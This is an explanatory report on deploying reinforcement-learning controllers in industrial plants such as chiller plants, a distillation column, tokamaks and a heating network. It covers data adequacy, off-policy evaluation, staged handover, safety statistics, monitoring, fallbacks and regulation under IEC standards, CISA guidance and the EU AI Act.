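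Hand-written rules had been running the plants, and the team had less than a year of logs. The rules were deterministic, and many settings never changed in the logs. Networks trained on this data predicted well, but often their predictions didn't depend on the actions at all. If a setting never changes, a network can predict the measurements without it.

The team found the problem by changing only one action in the network's input and comparing the response with what engineers expected. In one test, they changed the number of running chillers. In mild weather, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs about 700 kilowatts of cooling, and less when it needs about 2,800. Early versions of the network gave the same output regardless of the number of chillers. The team wrote a few dozen such tests, and their average error became the main criterion for deploying a new model.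 Choosing the network's inputs by hand reduced this error, although the ordinary prediction error sometimes rose.

Even the improved network could not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. The team then discarded the data recorded under the old rules, although there was about ten times as much of it, and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation. Every five minutes, this controller evaluated up to 100,000 combinations of settings and rejected those predicted to break a limit. It usually applied the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty, but occasionally chose an uncertain one to learn more. The team retrained the model every day.

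The controller cut energy use by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. These savings are good evidence that learning during operation works, but not that learning from an existing operator's records does.

The comparison with the old controller was more careful than in most such trials. The two controllers alternated daily for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. It had also tuned the old rules before the trial, which made them harder to beat. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the controller had fewer options.

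The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the measurements. It never broke the limits on actions, because it discarded any action that would break one before choosing. It met the limits on measurements about as often as the old rules did. Both sometimes broke them, partly because the team had set some limits too tightly. At other times the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. The building's own system checked every command and could change it or return to the old rules. Hand-written rules still decided how many chillers ran, because a chiller shouldn't start or stop more than once in two hours and the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

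*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues could not test which of their many adjustments mattered, because each test would have taken weeks on a real building.

Three differences may explain why conventional records were enough in China but not here. PID controllers there kept adjusting at least some of the fans and valves, and because their output depends on past errors as well as the current one, their records are more informative than those of fixed settings. Zhan and colleagues supplied the formula for fan energy, whereas the chiller model had to learn how every setting affected the energy use of the whole plant. Their policy also stayed close to recorded actions. Nobody has tried both methods on the same plant, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

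### A distillation column and its simulator

In early 2022, a learned controller ran part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days. It adjusted two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously set both valves by hand because neither PID control nor more advanced conventional methods had handled the disturbances caused by changes in the weather.

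The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator rather than from the operators' records, according to Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese automation company that developed it. Engineers built the simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming). They used past operating data only afterwards, to check whether the controller was stable and what it did when problems occurred.

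A simulator was probably a better choice than the operating log for this column, because the log is confounded when operators act on experience, whereas the effect of a valve follows largely from the plant's design. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a manual stage that the project added because past data also could not fully test the controller. The controller proposed valve settings, and operators typed them into the control system themselves. The engineers connected the controller directly only after this stage.

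The existing interlocks, which block dangerous operations, stayed in place during the trial, and staff could stop the controller and return to normal operation. Several operators called a manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. All of the column's products met the specification over the 840 hours, and Yokogawa reports that the trial required basically no human intervention. The project covered two valves and took a year and a half.

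Yokogawa then revised the controller, using data on how the first version had behaved, and the new version went into use in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, the plant's new owner, had formally adopted it after almost a year of use. Yokogawa credits the controller with a 40 per cent reduction in steam use. Its account gives no dates, production rates or weather conditions for this comparison, so the figure is much harder to assess than the savings in the two buildings.

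In November 2026 the technology became part of a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of CENTUM, the company's main plant control system, that supports "AI control" and has AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news article, adds that the learned controller runs as a block inside the ordinary control hardware and that operators monitor it as they would a PID loop. Including the technology in CENTUM makes it easier to install but doesn't show how many plants use it.

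Yokogawa has also developed a version that does depend on records. A diagram in *Refining India 2025* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, shows a customer supplying two years of process history. Deep learning turns this history into a simulator, in which FKDPP learns. Such a simulator can be as wrong about the effects of actions as the small room's false pair. If it is, more training would only make the controller better suited to the wrong plant. Somebody has to check whether the two years of history contain enough changes of target and other accidental experiments to prevent this.

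Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that it and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, had commissioned several of its learned controllers at a large gas facility. Le Fil IA reports early measurements of 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (a liquid that absorbs acid gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity. A detailed evaluation has yet to follow.

### Learning from past fusion experiments

Fusion research offers clearer examples of controllers that learned from archived data and then ran on a real machine, although the tokamak study described earlier tested its controllers only in a physics solver. In 2024, Seo, Kolemen and colleagues reported training a network on past discharges from DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the plasma's pressure and the risk of a tearing instability, which can end a discharge abruptly. A controller then learned inside this model to adjust the heating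 power and the shape of the plasma. In tests on the machine, the controller kept the predicted risk below a chosen threshold, while the existing control system turned its outputs into commands for the heating beams and coils. Another group trained a model on past discharges from HL-3, a tokamak in China, and the group's controller commanded the magnetic coils directly, about a thousand times a second.

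Conditions in these machines change much faster than in a server room, so nobody could step in by hand. But a discharge is short, and the next one starts afresh. The archives also differ from ordinary operating records because physicists plan discharges as experiments, varying the heating, shape and current from one to the next, which a factory has no reason to do. Success with such archives is therefore weak evidence that learned control would work in a plant that has run for years on the same settings.

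### A heating network that did not match its simulation

Few papers describe a learned controller that disappointed. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) discusses one that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. It had learned in a detailed simulation when to run two combined heat and power units and a boiler, and when to fill or empty a heat store. On the real network it operated stably but performed significantly worse than in the simulation.

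The engineers had calibrated the simulation against real measurements. Over two days, its total electrical energy was off by 6 per cent and its total gas energy by 5 per cent. Totals are a weak test of a simulation used for control, because errors at different times can cancel. Timing mattered because the controller was supposed to earn money by choosing the right hours to generate electricity. Several calibrated values were also at the edge of the range that the engineers allowed, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements.

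Lademann and colleagues describe other difficulties that a better algorithm alone wouldn't solve. The heat store has only three thermometers, too few to measure exactly how much heat is left. Manufacturers often don't disclose how their equipment's built-in controls work. Boilers lose efficiency with age, and each new component or electricity tariff may require a new simulation and new training.

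Every three minutes, the controller chose among three options for each of the four components. It could not stop a power unit that had run for less than three hours. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank left a fixed range, 45 to 85 °C during production, the plant went back to its old rules until the temperature returned to that range. These restrictions helped keep the network stable, but they also reduced what the controller could save.

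### Slow plants and careful handovers

The industrial cases have more in common in their surroundings than in their algorithms.

| Plant | Main source of training data | What the controller could change | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rooms | Records of PID controllers | 4, then 6, then all cooling units | PID control of the other units, until the last stage |
| Two buildings | The learned controller's own operation | Up to 12 settings of a chiller plant | Checks by the building's system and a return to the old rules |
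| Butadiene column | Simulator built from design information | Two valves | Interlocks, and operators who could stop it |
| Heating network | Calibrated simulator | Four components | Automatic return to the old rules |

These plants change slowly compared with a tokamak. The cooling controllers acted every five minutes and the heating controller every three. Even the unstable small room, left alone at two degrees above target, takes more than an hour and a half to pass 12 degrees, long enough for an alarm to sound and somebody to respond.

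But a fallback has to act before recovery becomes impossible. In the small room with limited fans, that point is 10 degrees above target, so a rule that returns control to the operator at 11 degrees would act too late. To set the threshold, an engineer needs to know how strong the fans are. Engineers on the real projects could rely on long experience of which conditions their old controllers could handle.

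The controllers also had limited authority. A distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, according to Bloor and colleagues, but the learned controller on the Yokkaichi column operated two valves. In the buildings and the heating network, the learned controllers chose settings, and conventional control loops made the fast adjustments needed to reach them. Only the server rooms eventually had a learned controller that set every fan and valve directly, and the published results for that stage cover a few days.

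### Failures that nobody publishes

Nearly everything known about these trials comes from people who built the controllers or had a stake in them. Trane employees helped write the account of the two buildings, Yokogawa sells the controller it describes, and a company that employs some of the server-room study's authors helped fund it. This affects which projects the public hears about, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

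Suppose 40 plants test learned controllers that save no energy, and weather, production and chance make the measured savings vary with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. About six plants will measure savings of more than 8 per cent, averaging about 12 per cent. If only those six plants publish, the literature will contain six successes with savings like those reported above. Alternating the controllers every day, as Luo and colleagues did, reduces the random variation and makes these false savings less likely. Comparing one week with another is less effective.

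Selection can distort the safety record even more. Engineers will never connect a controller that proposes something absurd during an offline check, and if a plant overheats on the second day of a trial, its owner has little reason to report it. Owners also choose where to allow trials, and they probably prefer equipment with spare capacity and an experienced crew.

Staff interventions can also hide a controller's mistakes. If staff take over whenever the temperature starts to climb, the log will contain no violations, however often the learned controller would have caused one. The number of times people or fallback systems stepped in would be more informative, but Zhan and colleagues do not report it for their 2,000 hours.

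## What should be shown before a learned controller takes over?

The published trials don't show how often learned controllers fail, so a plant owner needs evidence from their own plant. The owner can collect much of it before the new controller moves any valves.

### Auditing the records

The owner can ask how much of each action's variation the measurements fail to explain. To find out, an engineer predicts the recorded action from everything the incumbent could see and examines the errors. In the small room, the rule u = -0.8x predicts every fan setting exactly, so the log can't justify any model of the fans.

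Any leftover variation in the fan settings can be as useful for estimating the fans' effect as deliberate nudges of the same size, but only if it reached the plant. Suppose the log rounds fan settings to the nearest 0.05 units, while the fans receive the exact values. The rounding creates an apparent variation of 0.014 units in the log. With disturbances spread evenly up to 0.6 degrees, a year of rows then gives b = 0 with a standard error of 0.07, as if the fans had no effect. If the controller instead rounds the settings before sending them, the fans receive that variation and the estimate of b centres on 0.5.

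Unrecorded reasons can also produce leftover variation, so the owner should ask the staff what caused the largest departures from the usual rule.

The engineer audits coverage by running the new controller in its own model and counting how many of the resulting combinations of state and action resemble recorded ones. Checking temperatures alone isn't enough. With the false pair (0.78, 0.1) and a gain of 7.8, the simulated room stays within 0.6 degrees of target, well inside the recorded range, and only the actions, which reach 4.7 units, differ from those in the records.

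An audit can show that the records are inadequate. Passing it doesn't show that the model learned the right effects from them.

### Predicting the result of a changed action

The owner can test those effects by having the vendor write down predictions before anyone changes an action. In the small room, the operator could add or subtract 0.3 units by coin toss. The true model predicts a temperature difference of 0.3 degrees between the two choices, while the false pair predicts 0.06. After 133 steps, or about 11 hours, the standard error of b is 0.1, so the two models are four standard errors apart. Even if b were as high as 0.8, the room would stay within 2.8 degrees of target.

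This is stronger evidence than any test on held-out records, but it covers only the actions and conditions tried. In a server room with 22 actions, trying each one alone takes 22 tests, and trying every pair takes 231 more. A test on a cool day may also miss a valve that sticks in summer. The owner should at least ask for tests near the largest changes the controller will be allowed to make.

### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

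Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from records made under another one. Its basic form, importance weighting, counts a recorded decision more heavily if the new policy would make it more often than the operator did. The weight is

probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the operator

Suppose an operator chooses between normal and fast fans at random, using fast fans 10 per cent of the time, and the new policy always uses fast fans. Rows of data with fast fans get a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and the others get 0. In 1,000 rows, about 100 have fast fans, so the weighted average is the average result in those 100 rows. This works well for a single decision.

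For a sequence of decisions, the engineer multiplies the weights. An hour has 12 five-minute steps, and a recorded hour counts only if the operator chose fast fans at all 12. That happens once in a trillion hours, so such an hour gets a weight of a trillion. The estimate is correct on average, but in practice it is zero until such an hour appears in the data, and then it is enormous.

The effective sample size is the number of recorded hours divided by the average squared weight. It is roughly how many hours of operation under the new policy would be as informative as the recorded data.

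| Operator's use of fast fans | New policy's use of fast fans | Average squared weight, 1 step | Average squared weight, 12 steps | Effective hours in a year of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1.04 | 1.6 | 5,470 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 4,096 | 2 |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 1 trillion | Practically none |
| Never | 100% | Undefined | Undefined | None |

Even the policy in the first row becomes hard to evaluate over longer periods. Over a whole day (288 steps), the average squared weight is about 80,000, so about 220 years of records are needed to get one effective day of data.

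In the last row, the weight for fast fans would be 1/0, and there is no recorded result to multiply by it. A carelessly written program may still give an estimate without warning of the problem. Every recorded row has normal fans, which the new policy never uses, so every weight is 0 and the program estimates that the new policy will cause no violations. An owner who sees an estimate should therefore also ask for the effective sample size.

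The small room's operator has the same problem, because a gain of 2.2 produces the recorded action only when the temperature is exactly on target. Adding normally distributed random nudges to the operator's actions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, would make the weights finite if the new policy kept the same nudges. At one degree too warm, the average squared weight for a single step would be 1.04 for a gain of 0.9 but about 2,500 for a gain of 2.2.

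Some estimators avoid multiplying weights over long sequences by weighting the states that a policy visits. Others start from a model's prediction and use the weights only to correct its errors. Both can greatly reduce variance, but for an action the operator never took, the estimate still comes from the model. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for small changes to an existing policy that already varies its actions at random and logs their probabilities.

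### Running in parallel without authority

In a parallel run, the learned controller receives live measurements and logs its proposals while the incumbent continues to run the plant. Engineers can check whether the software handles missing readings, meets its deadlines and stays within its action limits. Operators can point out proposals that make no sense.

In a parallel run, the plant responds only to the existing operator's actions, so the run doesn't show what the learned controller's proposals would have done. Suppose the small room is one degree too warm and a controller with a gain of 7.8 runs alongside the operator. Without disturbances, it proposes -7.8, then -5.5, then -3.8, as the operator brings the temperature down. The controller looks aggressive but seems to settle. If it were in control and the fans could deliver its actions, those actions would be -7.8, +21.8 and -61.

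Like held-out records, a parallel run tests the model's predictions only for the incumbent's actions. Having operators carry out the proposed actions by hand, as at the Yokkaichi column, gives evidence about the ones they accept. But they will probably reject the strangest proposals, so the effects of those will stay unknown.

### Handing over in stages

The next step is to give the controller a few actions, a narrow range or a few supervised hours, and to extend its authority if all goes well. Good results at one stage don't guarantee good results at the next. In the room with two banks of fans, each with an effect of 0.25, suppose the learned controller runs one bank with a gain of 5 and the operator runs the other with the usual 0.8. Each deviation is then multiplied by

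1.1 - 0.25 × 5 - 0.25 × 0.8 = -0.35

The room recovers faster than under the operator alone, whose multiplier is 0.7, so an owner might hand over the second bank to the learned controller too. The multiplier then becomes 1.1 - 0.5 × 5 = -1.4, and the temperature error grows with every step.

Data from the first stage were enough to predict this. Handing over one bank lowered the multiplier by 1.05, from 0.7 to -0.35. If the banks are identical, handing over the second will lower it by another 1.05, to -1.4. One day of five-minute rows would give the first-stage multiplier with a standard error of about 0.06, so the engineer could have seen the danger in time. Each handover also changes the control rule, which creates variation that ordinary records lack. The owner can use this variation by requiring a written prediction for each stage and stopping if the plant doesn't behave as predicted,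 even if it performs better.

Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning doesn't by itself provide the stability guarantees that process engineers expect. A staged handover can provide evidence of stability, but only under the conditions it covers, so results from a mild week don't establish that the plant will be stable in a hot one.

### What clean operation proves

If violations occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(-λT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3, so T hours without a violation give a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 3/T on the rate.

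If a controller runs for 2,000 hours without a violation, about as many hours as Zhan and colleagues reported from their server rooms, the upper bound on its violation rate is 1.5 per 1,000 hours, or 13 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the hours alone can't show that. For the roughly 80 hours in which the learned controller ran every cooling unit, the same formula gives an upper bound of nearly one violation a day.

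Showing that the violation rate is below one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a violation, or 34 years. A single violation in that time raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. Running 34 identical plants for a year would also produce about 300,000 hours, but they would be equivalent evidence only if the plants' conditions were as varied as those the controller will meet.

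Hours of real operation aren't independent. If the dangerous condition is a heatwave that arrives at random about once a year, 2,000 hours of operation have an 80 per cent chance of missing it. Retraining also weakens the evidence. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so no version of its model ran for more than 24 hours. An owner who does this can still count the hours from earlier versions, but has to argue that the new version is no more dangerous than the old ones.

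IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, gives target failure rates for equipment that people rely on for protection, grouped into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table uses the standard's failure-rate bands for functions that operate continuously or more than once a year.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed to show a rate below the upper limit | Years |
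|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 |

The bound from 2,000 clean hours is 150 times the upper limit for the lowest level. The comparison is rough because not every violation is a dangerous failure, but it shows how little a clean trial can prove about rare accidents. Manufacturers of conventional safety equipment avoid a 34-year wait by combining component failure data with design analysis and a controlled development process, but nobody has comparable failure data for the ways a neural network can be wrong.

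### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Process plants avoid this problem by not relying on the ordinary controller for safety. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, engineers must assume that a control system causes a dangerous situation at least once every 100,000 hours on average, unless it meets the standard for safety systems. Separate protection layers, such as an automatic shutdown or a relief valve, have to reduce the remaining risk.

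A shutdown system is much easier to test than a controller. In the small room, it could be a second thermometer and a relay that stops the servers at a fixed temperature. An engineer can send it a false high reading and see whether it trips. After 300 successful tests, the same statistics put its chance of failing on demand below 1 per cent, if the tests represent real demands. Each test takes minutes, and the engineer doesn't need to know b.

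How often a safety system has to intervene still matters. If a shutdown system fails once in 100 demands and the controller makes one demand a year, the plant can expect an accident about once a century. With 13 demands a year, it can expect one roughly every eight years. IEC 61508 would also then rate the shutdown system by failures per hour, because it would no longer count as rarely used.

The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If both use the same thermometer, one false reading can mislead the controller and prevent the shutdown. A learned controller may also create situations the shutdown's designers did not consider, such as a temperature that rises faster than the equipment can lower it. The owner should therefore have the shutdown system reviewed for everything the new controller can do, rather than for what the old one usually did.

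### Watching for unfamiliar conditions

A monitor can compare each new combination of state and action with those in the records and successful tests. Checking each quantity against its own range isn't enough. Under the small room's operator, the temperature reached up to two degrees above target and the fan ran up to 1.6 units slower than usual, but never both together. A controller that combined them would pass both range checks and could send the room to 3.6 degrees above target in one step.

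A monitor built only from the operator's log has the opposite problem, because every change of gain moves the data off the recorded line and sets off the alarm. Deliberate tests must first widen the region the monitor permits. A second monitor can compare each measurement with the model's prediction. This may reveal clogged filters or a failing pump, but only after an action has had its effect.

Both need a threshold. A check every five minutes with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about three false alarms a day. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns that such errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment.

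Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the fallback. With the small room's fans limited to 2 units in either direction, full cooling has to start by the time the room is 4 degrees above target. The table shows how low the alarm threshold has to be for the fallback to start in time.

| Most the learned controller may slow the fans | Readings needed before the fallback acts | Highest safe threshold |
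|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 1 | 2.2 degrees |
| 0.5 units | 1 | 2.9 degrees |
| 0.5 units | 3 | 0.9 degrees |

With three readings, the alarm would go off during ordinary operation. Restricting the controller's actions is a better remedy because it gives the fallback more time.

With five-minute control steps, a person might be able to take over, but an automatic fallback is safer at night or during another emergency. CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Regular shifts without the learned controller would keep those skills in use. Lademann and colleagues note that even a good learned controller may behave quite unlike the familiar rules, which can make operators less willing to accept it. Operators then struggle to tell an unusual action from a wrong one, so they need agreed limits for when to step in.

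In the Darmstadt heating network, the learned controller resumes automatically after a takeover. This suits a brief disturbance, but if the controller caused the problem, it may cause it again. The owner can count all takeovers and require a person to approve the controller's return after, say, the second one in a day.

### When the new controller writes the log

Once the learned controller takes over, its own behaviour determines what the log contains. If it follows u = -2.2x exactly, the log again shows one action for each temperature. Better control also roughly halves the variance of the temperature, which further reduces the information in the log.

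Suppose the software keeps only recent rows and re-estimates a and b from them. The new log determines only the multiplier a - 2.2b, which is zero. The estimates can drift along the line a' = 2.2b' without fitting the log any worse, and the one-step design keeps giving a'/b' = 2.2. Nothing seems wrong until b' gets close to zero, where a small error in a' greatly changes the gain. The table assumes an error of 0.03, which is typical for about 1,000 rows.

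| Estimated b' | Gain, (2.2b' + 0.03)/b' | True multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | -0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | -0.15 |
| 0.02 | 3.7 | -0.75 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 | -1.50 |

In the last row, the room starts to swing. The swings happen under a new gain, so the log now contains data from two rules, and the software can estimate b correctly again. The controller settles, the old rows drop out of the log, and the drift starts over. Adaptive control engineers use the term "bursting" for this pattern of long quiet periods interrupted by sudden oscillations. In a 1985 paper, Brian Anderson traced it to a lack of persistent excitation.

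Retraining more often doesn't prevent bursting if the new rows contain no independent variation. The software can instead keep the rows from earlier tests permanently, reject physically impossible estimates, or stop updating when the information matrix is nearly impossible to invert. But old test rows become misleading if the equipment changes, so a plant that ages needs some continuing excitation. In the small room, permanent nudges of 0.05 units would raise the temperature variance by about 0.5 per cent and give a fresh estimate of b each month with a standard error of about 0.07.

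### What current rules and guidance require

CISA published its voluntary guidance in December 2025 with agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend testing AI on non-production systems, including setups with real control hardware, before any test in the plant. They advise owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs, set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and limit the AI's active control unless a person is involved in the decisions. They also recommend including procedures for bypassing the AI in the plant's existing safety plans.

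The agencies warn that models lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, and that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture. They do not propose a test of coverage or excitation. They advise refining models continually with new operating data, which is reasonable for many uses but could lead to the drift described above if there is no fresh excitation.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, including safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for such systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices to 2 August 2028. Separate requirements for machinery are due to apply by the later date. A high-risk system already in use when the rules start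 to apply is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, and the provision doesn't specify whether retraining counts.

Many learned controllers may fall outside these rules. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May before the amendment became law, are narrower and include only systems that directly protect the infrastructure, where a member state has designated the operator as critical. They include an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but not one that predicts network load. The assessment should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

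An energy-saving server-room controller with an independent shutdown would therefore probably not count as high-risk. If it had no such shutdown, the Act's wording would support a high-risk classification more strongly than the draft guidelines do. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

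For systems that do qualify, the Act comes closest to addressing coverage. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and to reflect the setting in which the system will operate. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. Article 15 requires systems that continue to learn to limit the risk that biased outputs will affect their future inputs, which is related to the loss of information after a takeover.

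Representative data can still lack excitation. The small room's log represents the room's normal temperatures perfectly but isn't enough to separate a from b. Technical standards could turn the general wording into specific tests, but most don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonized standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

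Functional-safety standards give only partial guidance. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above, but has no method for judging a learned controller. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI in safety functions, including changes in the data over time, but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers whether datasets are complete and representative, but is written for road vehicles.

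CISA already advises owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain the AI in their products. Without waiting for a standard, an owner could use the same contract to make vendors report the leftover variation for each action and the effective sample size behind each performance estimate, and predict in writing the results of a test the owner chooses.
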